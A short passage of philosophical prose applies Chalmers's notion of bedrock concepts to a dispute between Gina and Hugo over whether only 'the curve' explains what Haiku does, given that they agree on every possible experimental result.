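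Gina might still insist that only the curve explains what Haiku does, in a sense of "explains" that neither definition captures. Chalmers has no sure way to identify a bedrock concept, and he warns that people may call a concept bedrock when they have only failed to find the underlying disagreement. He also acknowledges a rival view on which no concepts are more basic than others, so elimination has no privileged stopping point. If explanation is bedrock, Gina's claim may be true and Hugo's false. But they already agree about the result of every possible experiment on Haiku, so they would have to settle the dispute by arguing about explanation.
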